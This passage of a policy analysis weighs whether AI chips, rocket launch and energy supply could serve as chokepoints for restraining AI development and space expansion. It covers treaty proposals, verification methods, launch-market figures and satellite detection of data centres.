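| Expected duration | Potentially decades | Until about 2040 |

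The last two differences explain why a hidden stock of 1.5 per cent of the world's chips is tolerable under Plan A but not under the MIRI draft. Under Plan A, its owner would need over a decade to gain a decisive advantage over rivals who were also improving. Under the MIRI draft, the owner could cross the fixed line within hours, and might eventually train something dangerous while everyone else stood still. Plan A tolerates more leakage only by allowing powerful AI to spread under supervision, which is a bad trade if even supervised AI at the level of the best human experts is too dangerous.

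Neither plan assumes that tracking will work forever. The MIRI draft claims to be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but warns that the longer they wait, the more hardware will spread and supply-chain bottlenecks will ease. It estimates that a pause by the United States alone would gain around six months before a Chinese company caught up, and a pause by both countries without global enforcement perhaps a couple of years. Astral Codex Ten thinks Plan A needs to achieve its purpose within a decade or two, citing the record of arms control. The START nuclear treaties lasted a few decades before the last one expired in 2026, and the 2015 agreement with Iran barely survived two years.

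A more drastic option is to dismantle the most advanced factories and the EUV machines. If the agreement then collapsed, countries would have to rebuild an industry before they could resume the race, and ASML needed about two decades to bring EUV from research to volume production. But the world would also lose the processors that the same factories make for phones, laptops and ordinary servers. And a project that had hidden 100,000 chips would be much more powerful if nobody else had any.

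### What the critics say

The main objections to Plan A are political. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* argues that the United States and China can share a fear and still disagree about who keeps the lead. Plan A attracts China by offering access to algorithms and time to catch up, which are the terms Washington is most likely to reject. A deal that preserved the American lead would look to Beijing like containment. Better monitoring can't help if no division of the benefits is acceptable to both countries.

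He also disputes that the system would work without trust. Each side would still have to trust the other's first declaration of its chips, the monitoring devices and the inspectors, and trust the other not to use inspections for spying. By his account, the project's own assessment lists core work on physical inspection and large-scale monitoring as not started or not on track. He thinks the plan treats Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands as minor complications, even though their companies occupy the stages of chip production with the fewest suppliers and their governments would want something in return for cooperating.

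Plan A also proposes "mutually assured compute destruction", a deterrent in which each country puts its data centres where the other can destroy them. For example, China's would be in Canada and America's in Mongolia. Friedman replies that nuclear deterrence relies on weapons that survive a first strike, whereas a vulnerable data centre gives the owner's rival a reason to strike first and the owner a reason to use it before losing it.

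The forecasters behind the plan concede much of this. Friedman reports that they individually give it only a 3 to 15 per cent chance of happening, and put the chance that the agreement collapses or becomes seriously impaired within ten years at about 48 per cent. If the yearly risk stayed constant, the agreement would have a 38 per cent chance of lasting fifteen years intact and a 4 per cent chance of lasting fifty. Those odds are high enough to gamble on for a fixed programme of safety research, but too low to support a long reflection.

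*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues more narrowly that the plan details how governments would monitor what every chip is doing but includes no procedure for making decisions. Governments would need one because the limit on AI has to change over time. Even if two governments could verify each other's compliance perfectly, they could still deadlock over whether the next step is safe, and each would then have a reason to leave the deal.

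The MIRI draft would require less of that bargaining, since a fixed line needs fewer decisions, but it would demand a larger sacrifice. It acknowledges that the agreement would forgo useful AI, give up the American lead, risk leaking secrets through inspections and impose costs on industry and financial markets, and that the political will for it doesn't exist. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* compares Plan A to a fairy tale in which world leaders suddenly set their interests aside, and the comparison fits the MIRI draft even better. Friedman would begin with narrow obligations and limited inspections. The MIRI draft would also proceed in stages, so the two differ more about the final agreement than about the first steps.

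### The verdict on leading-edge chips

| Criterion | In late 2026 | Likely trend | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few producers | One maker of EUV machines, three leading-edge chipmakers, three main memory makers | A separate Chinese supply chain by the 2030s | Passes now, but lasting restraint needs China's consent |
| No substitute | Ordinary computers are a poor one | Better algorithms reduce the chips needed every year | Passes for a few years, then fails unless research slows |
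| Bypass visible | Large data centres and chip factories are easy to find, smuggled chips and small sites are not | Harder as projects need fewer chips | Passes only for large projects |
| Long build-around time | Eleven to fifteen years for EUV | Shorter for whoever comes next | Passes for factories, fails for anyone with enough hidden chips |

The first verdict depends on who imposes the restraint. A Chinese EUV machine would end the ability of the United States and its allies to hold China back by refusing to sell, but under a joint agreement it would be one more machine for inspectors to monitor. If Baums is right that denying access to an input speeds up its replacement, refusing to sell now for the sake of rivalry may destroy the chokepoint before anyone can use it for restraint.

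Chips do well on necessity at present, since no one has trained a leading AI system without thousands of them. They do fairly well on separability because AI chips are specialised products that mostly go to data centres, so inspectors could control them without restricting the chips used in phones or cars. Separating running an AI system from training one is harder. The MIRI draft would have monitors begin by checking which of the two a chip is doing. But developers now train models partly by having them attempt millions of problems and rewarding the successes, and during those attempts the chips do much the same work as when a model answers a customer.

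## Can control of rocket launch restrain expansion into space?

Everything people have sent into orbit left Earth on a rocket, so whoever controlled all rocket launches could in principle stop humanity from expanding into space. Advocates of a long reflection want to postpone probes to other stars above all, but also industry beyond Earth and ownership claims on the Moon, planets and asteroids. Some of these steps would be much harder to undo than others.

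Claims are the easiest to undo, since governments can change laws and boundaries. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 treats space as a commons that no country may claim, a norm that Project Ploughshares' *Freedom in outer space at risk* traces to Sputnik. But a 2015 American law lets companies own what they mine there. An article from Georgia Tech describes the worry that a country could shut others out of valuable sites by declaring safety zones around its scientific work. Once companies have spent billions at such a site, their government will be reluctant to give it up.

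Industry in space is harder to undo because it could grow by using local materials and sunlight. Self-replicating probes are the extreme case. *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011) points out that the senders would need to build only the first generation, because each probe would copy itself from whatever it found on arrival. Kowald's *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?* (2016) argues that copying errors would accumulate until the whole line of probes failed. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) counters that expansion continues as long as probes replicate faster than they fail. Even a line that eventually died out could do a great deal first, and nobody on Earth could call it back.

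Restraint has to work before anything leaves, because settlers would also be hard to punish afterwards. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) notes that if an aggressor conquered an occupied galaxy, its neighbours might need millions of years to find out and respond, and each would prefer to leave the job to someone else. Settlers might also waste enormous resources racing one another to new stars. One rogue star system might create suffering on a vast scale or, if physics allows, set off a process that destroyed everything within its reach.

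### One company and fewer than fifteen countries

Rocket launch looks like a near-monopoly if the restricted activity needs thousands of tonnes in orbit. American companies made 47 orbital launches in the third quarter of 2025, Chinese companies 24 and Russia 6, according to BryceTech's *Global Orbital Space Launches Q3 2025* (2025). SpaceX alone made 170 attempts in 2025, about 52 per cent of the world total, according to PitchBook's *SpaceX Initiation Report* (2026). Its lead is much greater by mass. Contrary Research's *Breaking Down the Orbital Launch Market* puts its share of mass at 84 per cent in July 2025. Third-quarter data in Geekspin's *Elon Musk says SpaceX will carry 99% of Earth’s cargo to space* put it at 83 per cent, with eight Chinese rockets together carrying 8.6 per cent.

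This lead is recent. In the third quarter of 2021, China's main state launch company carried 45 tonnes to orbit and SpaceX carried 33, according to Payload's *Orbital Launches in Q3, by the Numbers*. SpaceX has since become far cheaper than its rivals by landing and reusing the lower stage of its Falcon rockets. It is now testing Starship, a much larger rocket designed so that both stages can be reused.

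A podcast episode announced in Forethought's *ForeWord* (2026) in November says SpaceX could give the United States around 99 per cent of the world's launch capacity once Starship is flying. The figure depends on how often Starship flies. Elon Musk, SpaceX's founder, forecast the same share of payload mass assuming Starship flies several times a day, and said the share would hold even if everyone else tripled their launch rate.

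His claim holds arithmetically if Starship does fly that often. The world's rockets carried 616 tonnes in the third quarter of 2025, of which SpaceX's rivals carried about 100 tonnes, a rate of 400 a year. If they tripled that to 1,200 tonnes, SpaceX would need to carry about 119,000 tonnes a year to have 99 per cent of the total. That is nearly 60 times what it carried in 2025, and would take about 790 Starship flights with 150 tonnes each. American regulators have so far approved sites for 145 Starship launches a year. With 145 full flights and its existing Falcon traffic, SpaceX would have about 95 per cent.

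Starship is also late. In 2025 Musk expected it to fly real payloads frequently in 2026 (Asianet Newsable, *Elon Musk Says SpaceX Could Control Nearly All Orbital Payloads By 2027*). Its thirteenth test flight, in July 2026, still followed a planned suborbital path (Milbank, *Space Business Review*, 2026). Even so, Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) estimates that its rivals trail it by three to five years on key milestones. China's Long March 9, designed to carry 150 tonnes, should first fly between 2030 and 2033. Blue Origin's New Glenn carries 45 tonnes, and the company has shelved work on reusing its upper stage.

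If a few tonnes are enough, there are many more suppliers. Geopolitical Futures' *Chokepoints in Space Power* counts fewer than fifteen countries that can launch their own satellites, out of some 80 that have operated one. About as many countries can make fissile material. BryceTech's *Q1 2026 Global Space Activity* (2026) counts 25 launch providers that flew in 2025. That is too many for a control that a single willing seller could break. At its 8.6 per cent share of the total mass launched in 2025, China could lift more than 200 tonnes a year without SpaceX.

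### Why only rockets reach orbit

Reaching orbit depends mostly on speed. A satellite in low orbit travels at about 7.8 kilometres a second, fast enough that it keeps falling around the Earth instead of hitting it. A balloon can carry instruments to 40 kilometres, but they fall straight back down when released. An aircraft can carry a rocket some of the way up, but the rocket still has to supply almost all the speed.

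A rocket reaches orbit by expelling exhaust backwards. It needs to gain about 9.4 kilometres a second, including losses to gravity and air resistance. If its exhaust leaves at 3.5 kilometres a second, the rocket equation gives a ratio of starting mass to final mass of e^(9.4/3.5), or about 15. More than 90 per cent of the rocket's launch mass therefore has to be propellant, which is why rockets are huge and their payloads small.

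A projectile launched by a gun doesn't have to carry propellant for the launch, but it has to gain all its speed in the thickest part of the atmosphere. To reach 8 kilometres a second in a barrel a kilometre long, it would have to endure more than 3,000 times the force of gravity. It would also need a small rocket of its own, because an object fired from the ground falls back to the ground unless something changes its course higher up. A space elevator, a cable reaching more than 36,000 kilometres up, would need a material much stronger for its weight than anything engineers can yet make in long pieces.

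However, no law of nature rules out these alternatives to rockets in the way that nuclear physics rules out a bomb without fissile material. A kilogram in low orbit has only about 9 kilowatt-hours of energy, and that much electricity costs a dollar or two. The difficulty is delivering the energy, and engineers may find another way to do that over the centuries a long reflection might last. On the Moon they would already have a good alternative, because it has no air and weak gravity.

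### Seeing a launch and seeing inside it

A rocket launch is extremely hard to hide. The United States and other powers built early-warning satellites to detect missile attacks, and the satellites' infrared sensors usually pick up a rocket's hot exhaust within a minute or so. Analysts can work out the rocket's speed and direction by following the bright spot. Radars and telescopes then track the objects it releases.

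But a rocket reaches orbit in about ten minutes. A government that detected a forbidden launch by its exhaust would have almost no time to stop it, so the best time for enforcement is before the countdown. Most orbital rockets use large fixed pads that inspectors could easily find, though some small payloads can be launched without them. In 1998 a Russian submarine put two small German satellites into orbit with a converted ballistic missile.

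The purpose of a payload is much harder to see. A protective shell covers it during launch, and its owner can describe it as anything plausible. The United States has flown its X-37B spaceplane since 2010 without disclosing everything it carries. Mining robots meant to supply a lunar station with oxygen could look much like robots meant to found an independent industry, and the two might differ only in software. Satellite observation cannot reveal the purpose, so inspectors would need to open the payload and examine its software, which would expose military and commercial secrets.

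Tracking also gets worse with distance. In 2020 astronomers found what they took for a small asteroid and later identified as the upper stage of an American rocket launched to the Moon in 1966. Nobody had tried to hide that stage, and a spacecraft meant to avoid detection could be harder to find because it could be made small, dark and radio-silent.

To leave low Earth orbit altogether, a craft has to gain about another 3 kilometres a second, which takes either a large tank of propellant or a small electric engine running for months. Observers may therefore notice the departure, although by then it is too late to prevent it by inspecting the launch.

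### How long newcomers take

Recent entrants have reached orbit at very different speeds.

| Entrant | Started | First reached orbit | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galactic Energy (China) | 2018 | 2020 | About 3 years |
| SpaceX (United States) | 2002 | 2008 | 6 years |
| Skyroot (India) | 2018 | 2026 | 8 years |
| Rocket Lab (United States and New Zealand) | 2006 | 2018 | About 12 years |
| South Korea's Nuri rocket | 2010 | 2022 | 12 years |
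| North Korea | First attempt in 1998 | 2012 | 14 years |
| Blue Origin (United States) | 2000 | 2025 | About 24 years |

The fast companies could hire engineers and buy parts from an established national industry. The two countries in the table had much less to start from, yet even North Korea, under heavy sanctions, needed only 14 years from its first attempt. These times are for reaching orbit with any payload, and most of these rockets carry between a few hundred kilograms and a few tonnes. A newcomer would need longer to lift as much as a Falcon or a Starship.

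Governments have tried to lengthen these times since 1987, when seven of them set up the Missile Technology Control Regime. It now has 35 members, who agree on common rules for exporting rockets and their parts. Like the Nuclear Suppliers Group, it has no treaty and works by consensus. Its strictest rules cover rockets that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres, roughly what delivering a simple nuclear warhead requires. They also apply to space launchers, because a rocket that can put a satellite into orbit can be modified to carry a warhead to another continent.

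The regime worked best where a country depended on foreign help or American goodwill. Argentina abandoned its Condor II missile in the early 1990s under American pressure. South Africa gave up its launcher at about the same time. In 1993 Russia, facing American sanctions, backed out of a deal to teach India how to make an engine that burns liquid hydrogen, and sold it finished engines instead. India needed the engine to launch heavier satellites, and first reached orbit with its own version in January 2014. Technical difficulties in India probably explain some of those twenty years, but losing Russia's help in making the engine must also have slowed it down.

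The failures of the Missile Technology Control Regime resemble those of nuclear controls. Its export rules don't stop a country from developing rockets itself, or outsiders from trading with one another. North Korea and Iran built launchers with technology derived from Soviet Scud missiles, and North Korea sold missiles to Iran. China has promised to follow the regime's guidelines but has never joined. At least four more countries (Israel, Iran, North Korea and South Korea) have reached orbit since the regime began in 1987, or about one a decade. The regime was also never meant to stop established space powers, the countries most likely to expand into space.

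### How much has to leave Earth?

A near-monopoly on heavy launch can help restrain expansion into space only if expansion needs heavy launch. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) tried to work out how little a civilisation would need to reach other galaxies. They distinguish the replicator, which copies itself on arrival, from the probe, which consists of the replicator and the rocket that slows it down.

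They take 500 tonnes as the upper limit on the replicator's mass, from a cautious 1980 design. But an acorn weighing a gram can build an oak that makes more acorns, and an *E. coli* bacterium weighing less than a trillionth of a gram can copy itself. They settle on 30 grams, including an artificial intelligence and small manipulator arms. A probe able to slow this replicator down would weigh 5 kilograms with an antimatter rocket and travel at 99 per cent of the speed of light. With nuclear fusion it would weigh 15 tonnes and travel at 80 per cent of the speed of light, and with nuclear fission it would weigh 35 tonnes and travel at 50 per cent. A probe with no rocket might weigh 1 kilogram, if it went to a galaxy so distant that the expansion of the universe would slow it down.

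Falcon 9 can already carry 15 tonnes to low orbit, and New Glenn can carry 35. Even the 500-tonne replicator would take four Starship flights, or about two and a half years of China's launches at the 2025 rate. If a 30-gram replicator were enough, any university satellite could carry it.

These masses are guesses about technology that may be centuries away. Armstrong and Sandberg ask only what known physics allows and assume that people will eventually be able to copy anything nature does. It also seems implausible that a nuclear rocket could burn up its own structure until only 30 grams were left, because a reactor can't shrink that far and keep working. But the masses range from 30 grams to 500 tonnes, a factor of nearly 17 million, and nobody knows where in that range the real threshold lies. To be safe, a regulator would have to inspect every payload, however small, rather than rely on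 a tonnage limit.

### When industry in space can launch for itself

In Armstrong and Sandberg's scenario, fixed electromagnetic launchers in space would accelerate the probes, and industry in space would build both. So launch from Earth is necessary only for the equipment that starts this industry.

"Eternity in Six Hours" describes a plan that begins with a square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. The panels would power machines that mine the planet, make more panels and launch them into orbit around the sun to gather more energy. On the paper's assumptions, a square metre of panel gathers enough energy in five years to lift the material for more than 600 others. By its calculations, the machines would take Mercury apart in 31 years, with most of the mass leaving in the last four.

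Bringing that first square kilometre from Earth would be difficult but possible. Forethought's figures for lightweight solar arrays imply a mass of roughly 1,200 to 2,200 tonnes, or 8 to 15 Starship loads, and moving it from low orbit to Mercury would take many more loads of propellant. Sending machines that could make panels from local rock would require launching much less mass.

The faster industry in space can grow, the less valuable a lead in launch capacity becomes. If space industry grows by a factor *g* each year, an actor that starts with a fraction *f* of its rival's equipment reaches any given size ln(1/*f*) / ln(*g*) years after the rival. An actor whose rival holds 99 per cent of launch capacity might start with only 1 per cent as much equipment. Under Armstrong and Sandberg's assumptions, industry grows about 2.7-fold a year once the process is under way, which would put that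 actor less than five years behind. With growth of 10 per cent a year, it would be 48 years behind.

Once industry in space can build its own vehicles, closing every launch pad on Earth would have no effect on it. Escaping from the Moon takes less than a twentieth of the energy per kilogram that escaping from Earth does, and escaping from a small asteroid takes hardly any. Industry could also reach this point without anyone breaking a rule. A company might get permission to make oxygen on the Moon, then metal, then spare parts, and each step would look like an ordinary way to save on expensive deliveries from Earth. Together, these permitted steps could openly build a way around the launch chokepoint.

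Computer chips would probably be among the last things a settlement learned to make, because few factories on Earth can make them. Whoever controlled launch could keep some control over the settlement by rationing chips, even after losing control of all heavier goods. But chips are light enough for one large rocket to carry tens of thousands, so a settlement could stockpile enough for decades unless rationing began first.

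### Data centres in orbit

Cheap launch could also weaken chip controls that work well on the ground. Google and SpaceX both plan to put AI data centres in orbit, where solar panels get nearly constant sunlight. In early 2026 SpaceX asked American regulators for permission to operate up to a million data-centre satellites. China already has 12 satellites that have run a language model.

Whether it makes sense to put data centres in orbit depends mainly on the cost of launch, which is now about $1,500 per kilogram. Forethought estimates that orbital data centres would cost about the same as those on Earth if launch cost around $100 per kilogram. It compares the cost of a one-gigawatt data centre over five years, including $25.6 billion for computing hardware in every case.

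| Site | Cost over five years |
|---|---|
| Earth, connected to the power grid | $37.6 billion |
| Earth, with its own solar and gas power | $36.8 billion |
| Orbit, launch at $250 per kilogram | $48.2 billion |
| Orbit, launch at $100 per kilogram | $35.0 billion |
| Orbit, launch at $50 per kilogram | $30.3 billion |

Launching on Starship could cost about $93 per kilogram if each booster and each upper stage flew ten times, based on Forethought's assumptions about building and running costs. SpaceX has caught and reflown a booster, but by early 2026 it had not caught or reflown an upper stage.

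Several other things would have to go right. About 9 per cent of the chips might fail each year, though the true rate in orbit is unknown. With nobody there to replace them, that would leave 62 per cent working after five years. The links between satellites are too slow for training the largest models, so orbital data centres would at first mainly run models trained on the ground. Google hopes to improve the links by flying satellites in tight formation. The 145 Starship launches a year that regulators now allow would put only about half a gigawatt of computing into orbit. Cooling would be a small part of the cost if lightweight radiators work as well in space as ground tests suggest, though many people think it is the fatal problem.

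Forethought thinks orbital data centres are unlikely to provide a meaningful share of computing before 2030 but could provide much or even most of the computing capacity companies add during the 2030s. In *Orbital Data Centers Beyond the Grid*, the consultancy Bain expects them to begin to pay off by the mid-2030s. A commenter on Forethought's newsletter put the chance of either launch at $100 per kilogram or daily Starship flights by 2032 below 5 per cent. Starship's delays so far support the sceptics on timing, though none of the obstacles looks permanent.

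If orbital computing does become cheap, it will avoid many of the checks available to inspectors on the ground, such as building permits, grid records and site visits. Forethought notes that developers might exploit gaps in jurisdiction. It also expects designers to leave out docking ports and external data connections so that rivals can't steal a model, but this would also keep inspectors out. An owner could pass an inspection before launch with no model on the satellites, then upload a forbidden one once they were in orbit.

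A large project would be hard to hide in orbit, however. A hundred thousand H100 chips draw about 130 megawatts. Powering them would take some 660,000 square metres of solar panels like those on SpaceX's newest satellites, all visible from the ground. Inspectors would therefore know roughly how much computing was in orbit and who owned it, but not what it was doing. A treaty on chips would need to require that they be counted at the launch pad and launched with monitoring hardware on board. Governments could also destroy an orbital data centre more easily than one under a mountain, though the debris might damage everyone's satellites.

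### Blocking launches or attaching conditions

The simplest way to use the chokepoint would be to ban all launches beyond Earth orbit. The ban would be easy to state and violations easy to recognise, but for as long as the reflection lasted, it would have to stop everyone who wanted to go. It would also prevent scientific probes and asteroid defence, and overturn the norm of free access to space that governments have accepted since 1957.

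Forethought's August 2026 proposal would let people leave the solar system only if every probe carried a superintelligent AI, which Forethought calls a nightwatchman. The AI would remain more powerful than anyone else in the new colony. It would stop the settlers from doing a few forbidden things, such as creating vast suffering or building something that could destroy other star systems, and would otherwise let them govern themselves. Any probe leaving the colony would have to carry a copy of the AI. The copies would also accept new rules from legitimate authorities, for example after somebody discovered another way to destroy the universe.

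Conditions have a clear advantage over a ban because people who can leave lawfully have less reason to build a secret rocket. In principle, conditions also solve the problem of industry in space, since the monitor travels with the settlers and controls the next launch site too. Launch from Earth would then have to be a checkpoint only until the first monitored colonies existed.

Each probe's monitor has to be nearly perfect. The fastest probes Armstrong and Sandberg consider could reach about 4 billion galaxies. If one probe went to each galaxy, and each monitor had only a one-in-a-billion chance of failing, about four would fail, and a single failure might be enough for disaster. If all the monitors were identical, one bug could affect them all. Forethought suggests using different designs, but each extra design adds another chance of a flaw.

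Forethought admits that its scheme would lock in whatever rules the monitors enforced. Overly strict rules could prevent moral progress, and rules that were too loose or too easy to change would let dangerous settlers get around them. Nobody can guarantee today that the monitors would enforce only the narrow code, and Forethought says it would probably oppose the idea without such a guarantee.

Choosing the rules is also a main purpose of a long reflection. Forethought accepts that departures might have to wait until people have thought enough about the rules, and perhaps until technology is nearly mature. So a ban would still be needed at the beginning, but conditions for departure would give it an end point, which may make it easier for governments to accept.

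Governments could attach more modest conditions to launches now. The Outer Space Treaty makes each state responsible for its companies' activities in space, and American regulators already review the payloads of commercial launches. Regulators could require inspections of any self-replicating machinery, or limit what a lunar factory makes for itself. These rules need no new technology, but they would have to apply in every country with a launch pad.

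### The verdict on rocket launch

| Criterion | In late 2026 | Likely trend | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few producers | SpaceX dominates heavy launch, but more than ten countries can launch a small payload | More large reusable rockets, first in China | Passes only if expansion needs thousands of tonnes |
| No substitute | Nothing else reaches orbit from Earth | Easier launch from the Moon and asteroids | Passes until industry in space can launch for itself |
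| Bypass visible | Launches are obvious, the purposes of payloads are not | Harder as traffic grows | Passes for rockets, but payloads need inspection |
| Long build-around time | Three to fourteen years for most newcomers, three to five for Starship's rivals | Shorter as parts and skills spread | Fails against countries that already have rocket industries |

Expansion into space is easier to separate from other uses of rockets than it first appears. Nearly all launches put satellites into orbit around Earth for communications, navigation, weather forecasting or spying, and no government would agree to go without those for decades. A rule against going beyond Earth orbit would still allow them, and observers could check much of the compliance by tracking where spacecraft went. The distinction will become less clear if companies begin refuelling spacecraft or building large structures in orbit,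 because equipment for those jobs could also support a departure from Earth orbit.

Expansion into space requires rocket launch only until a self-sufficient factory has left Earth. To restrain expansion, a launch control would therefore have to stop every such factory, though it could let through thousands of ordinary satellites. A careful limit on the number of launches would fail completely if one of them carried such a factory.

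## Can energy supply serve as a chokepoint?

Enriching uranium, training an AI system and launching a rocket all take energy. Researchers may find ways to use fewer chips, but no discovery will remove the need for energy, because the laws of thermodynamics don't allow physical work without it. Energy therefore meets the condition of necessity better than any other input, but it is also the least scarce. The Earth's surface receives as much energy from the sun in about two hours as people use in a year, and every country generates some electricity.

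Every project physically requires some energy, but not necessarily much. Gaseous diffusion, the main American method of enriching uranium during the Cold War, took about 2,400 kilowatt-hours per unit of enrichment work, while a modern centrifuge takes about 50. The energy needed for computing may fall by a much larger factor. An H100 chip uses roughly 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation, more than 200 million times the theoretical minimum for erasing one bit of information at room temperature. Each operation involves many bits, so the real margin is smaller, but probably still a factor of many thousands.

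### Few exporters of fuel, many makers of electricity

Oil and gas exports can look like a chokepoint. The United States, Saudi Arabia and Russia together produce about 40 per cent of the world's oil. Duncan Wood notes in *Chokepoints and the New Geography of Power* (2026) that Russia, at its peak, supplied about 40 per cent of the European Union's gas imports. Much of that gas came through pipelines, which tie particular buyers to particular sellers. A country with little fuel of its own may depend on a few foreign governments, at least until it finds other sellers, as Germany did.

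Electricity has far more producers because people can generate it from many different sources. According to the International Energy Agency's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate as power systems adjust* (2026), renewables supplied 33 per cent of the world's electricity in 2025, and coal supplied nearly as much. Most of the rest came from gas and nuclear power. A holder would need to control coal mines, gas fields, rivers, uranium, wind and sunlight to control the whole supply.

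Chips run equally well on electricity from any source, so a shortage of one fuel mostly changes which power stations run. When gas became expensive in 2026, several Asian and European countries burned more coal instead. The IEA forecast that coal-fired generation would rise by 1.4 per cent that year, after staying roughly level in 2025 (Jordan Times, *Coal-fired power generation rising globally on Mideast war — IEA*, 2026).

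Solar power is growing fast enough to match a very large loss of fuel. By November 2026 the world had lost 60 billion cubic metres of gas because of the war around the Strait of Hormuz, according to Anews' *Hormuz supply shock reshaping how countries meet their energy needs* (2026). Power stations that turned half of that gas's energy into electricity would have made about 300 terawatt-hours. The IEA expected solar output to grow by about 600 terawatt-hours in 2026. The new panels couldn't fully replace the lost gas, because they weren't all in the countries that lost it and they produce nothing at night.

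Vehicles and rockets are less flexible than power stations because they need a compact fuel. But coal can replace oil for these uses too if it is chemically converted into liquid fuel. South Africa made a good part of its petrol and diesel from coal while other countries refused to sell it oil. With enough electricity, engineers can also make hydrogen rocket fuel from water.

The elasticity of substitution is therefore close to zero between energy and a project's other inputs, but high between different sources of electricity. The elasticity between sources is the one that matters for a control, because a holder can withhold only particular sources.

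### How long does it take to build a power supply?

An excluded buyer could build its own power stations. These are rough times for the mid-2020s.

| What to build | Usual time | Main cause of delay |
|---|---|---|
| Solar farm | 1–2 years | Permits and grid connections, which can add several years |
| Gas plant with a large turbine | 4–7 years | Waiting for the turbine |
| Large transformer | 2–4 years | Waiting for space in a factory's schedule |
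| Nuclear reactor | 5–7 years in China, 10–18 in recent Western projects | Construction |

Construction accounts for most of the lead time only for nuclear plants. Turbines and transformers have long lead times because orders, driven partly by AI, exceed what factories can produce. A buyer in a hurry can install dozens of small gas engines instead, and a government can move its own project to the front of the queue.

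Arranging power for a data centre can take longer than building the rest of it. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the largest AI sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, while GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) gives a range from just over a year to about 3.6 years. The wait for power is one reason developers now build their own supply. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) reports that developers of the largest proposed AI campuses plan to run them entirely off the grid.

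Some energy equipment does come from very few suppliers. Three companies, GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, make most large gas turbines. China makes more than 80 per cent of solar panels and nearly all of the silicon wafers inside them. The United States has only one producer of the special steel used in transformer cores.

A refusal at any one stage of production can stop an evader from getting a leading-edge chip, but a control on electricity has to block solar, wind, gas, coal and nuclear power, because an evader needs only one of them. If each of these five blocks independently has a 90 per cent chance of holding, the chance that all five hold is only 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent.

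Transformers come closest to a stage that all energy supplies share, because nearly every large supply uses them to change the voltage. But their basic design, an iron core wound with copper wire, dates from the 1880s. A state that couldn't buy the best steel could use a poorer grade and accept the wasted power.

A state with a working grid doesn't have to build new power plants to supply a forbidden project. An aluminium smelter that makes 600,000 tonnes a year draws about a gigawatt. A government could close the smelter and send that power to the project as soon as the cables were connected.

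### Finding one gigawatt

A site that draws 1 gigawatt all year uses 8.76 terawatt-hours (1 gigawatt × 8,760 hours), which is 0.03 per cent of the 28,600 terawatt-hours of electricity the world used in 2025. The IEA expects world use to grow by 3.6 per cent in 2026, enough for about 117 more such sites, or one every three days.

A site of this size would be almost as well hidden in national statistics. China uses roughly 10,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, so a 1 per cent error in its total would equal the consumption of eleven such sites. A single site would be noticeable only in a small country. In Iceland, which uses about 20 terawatt-hours a year, it would raise consumption by more than 40 per cent.

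At a single site, however, a gigawatt of demand is hard to miss. The largest AI data centre in November 2026 was New Carlisle in Indiana, which Amazon built for the AI company Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the power capacity of its computing equipment at about 1,037 megawatts, ahead of Colossus 2 in Tennessee at 946 and Stargate Abilene in Texas at 824. The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. The data centre figures exclude cooling and other overheads, which typically add 20 to 40 per cent at full load.

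Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how its researchers find data centres without the owners' help. After reading that Amazon was building somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched satellite images for newly cleared land and recognised the buildings because they looked like those at an Amazon site in Indiana. From above, a data centre looks like a warehouse, but it has rows of cooling units, backup generators and an electrical substation nearby. Permits often list the number and size of the generators.

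Analysts can also estimate a data centre's power from its cooling equipment, because nearly all the electricity that enters the building leaves as heat. They count the cooling units, measure their fans and work out how much heat they can remove. At a Google building in Omaha, they counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each and calculated a capacity of 210.5 megawatts, which almost exactly matched the water flow in a permit. Epoch AI thinks its estimates of computing power supply are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80 per cent of the time. Misidentifying the equipment can produce much larger errors. At a Microsoft building in Wisconsin, the researchers mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got an impossible 1.5 gigawatts.

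The method also works in China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes a site in Inner Mongolia whose computing equipment draws an estimated 170 megawatts. The analysts took water vapour above the cooling towers, parked cars and coloured blurs on the fans as signs that buildings were running. (Turning blades can leave coloured blurs because a satellite can record each colour at a slightly different moment.) Builders began clearing the land in October 2023, and the first building was running by June 2025. Anyone watching from the start would have had 20 months' warning, less than the two-year response time in the earlier examples.

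Independent observation matters because owners' accounts can be wrong. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared announcements with images of sites in the United Arab Emirates and Memphis and found inconsistencies at both. In Memphis, an environmental group flew a thermal camera over xAI's data centre in 2025 and found 33 of its 35 gas turbines hot, although the mayor had said only 15 were running. Governments can also afford to watch large areas. Commercial images start at about 15 dollars per square kilometre, so one pass over all of China would cost around 144 million dollars at that price.

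Epoch AI estimates that by 3 December 2026 its database covered only 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 per cent interval of 30 to 79 per cent. It warns that sites below 100 megawatts are easy to miss and may together hold a lot of computing capacity.

Power is also a poor guide to a site's computing capacity. Horinger has about 18 per cent of Colossus 2's power but only 7 per cent of its computing capacity, because Huawei's chips do less work per watt. A site that draws a steady gigawatt could also be a smelter rather than a data centre. An analyst could check by watching for deliveries, because a smelter that size would need more than a million tonnes of raw material a year, brought by train or ship.

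### Why a threat to cut the power is hard to believe

Suppose outsiders find a forbidden site in China that draws a gigawatt, and somehow gain the power to restrict the country's whole electricity supply. The site uses less than 0.1 per cent of that supply. If the outsiders cut the supply by 90 per cent, hospitals, water pumps and food storage would fail across the country, but the remaining electricity would still be more than a hundred times what the site needs. The government would decide who got it, and a government that valued the project enough to provoke the cut would probably supply the site first.

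North Korea comes close to this situation. It generates less than a tenth as much electricity per person as South Korea, and in 2017 the UN limited its imports of refined oil to 500,000 barrels a year. Its people go without light and heating, but the government has continued to enrich uranium.

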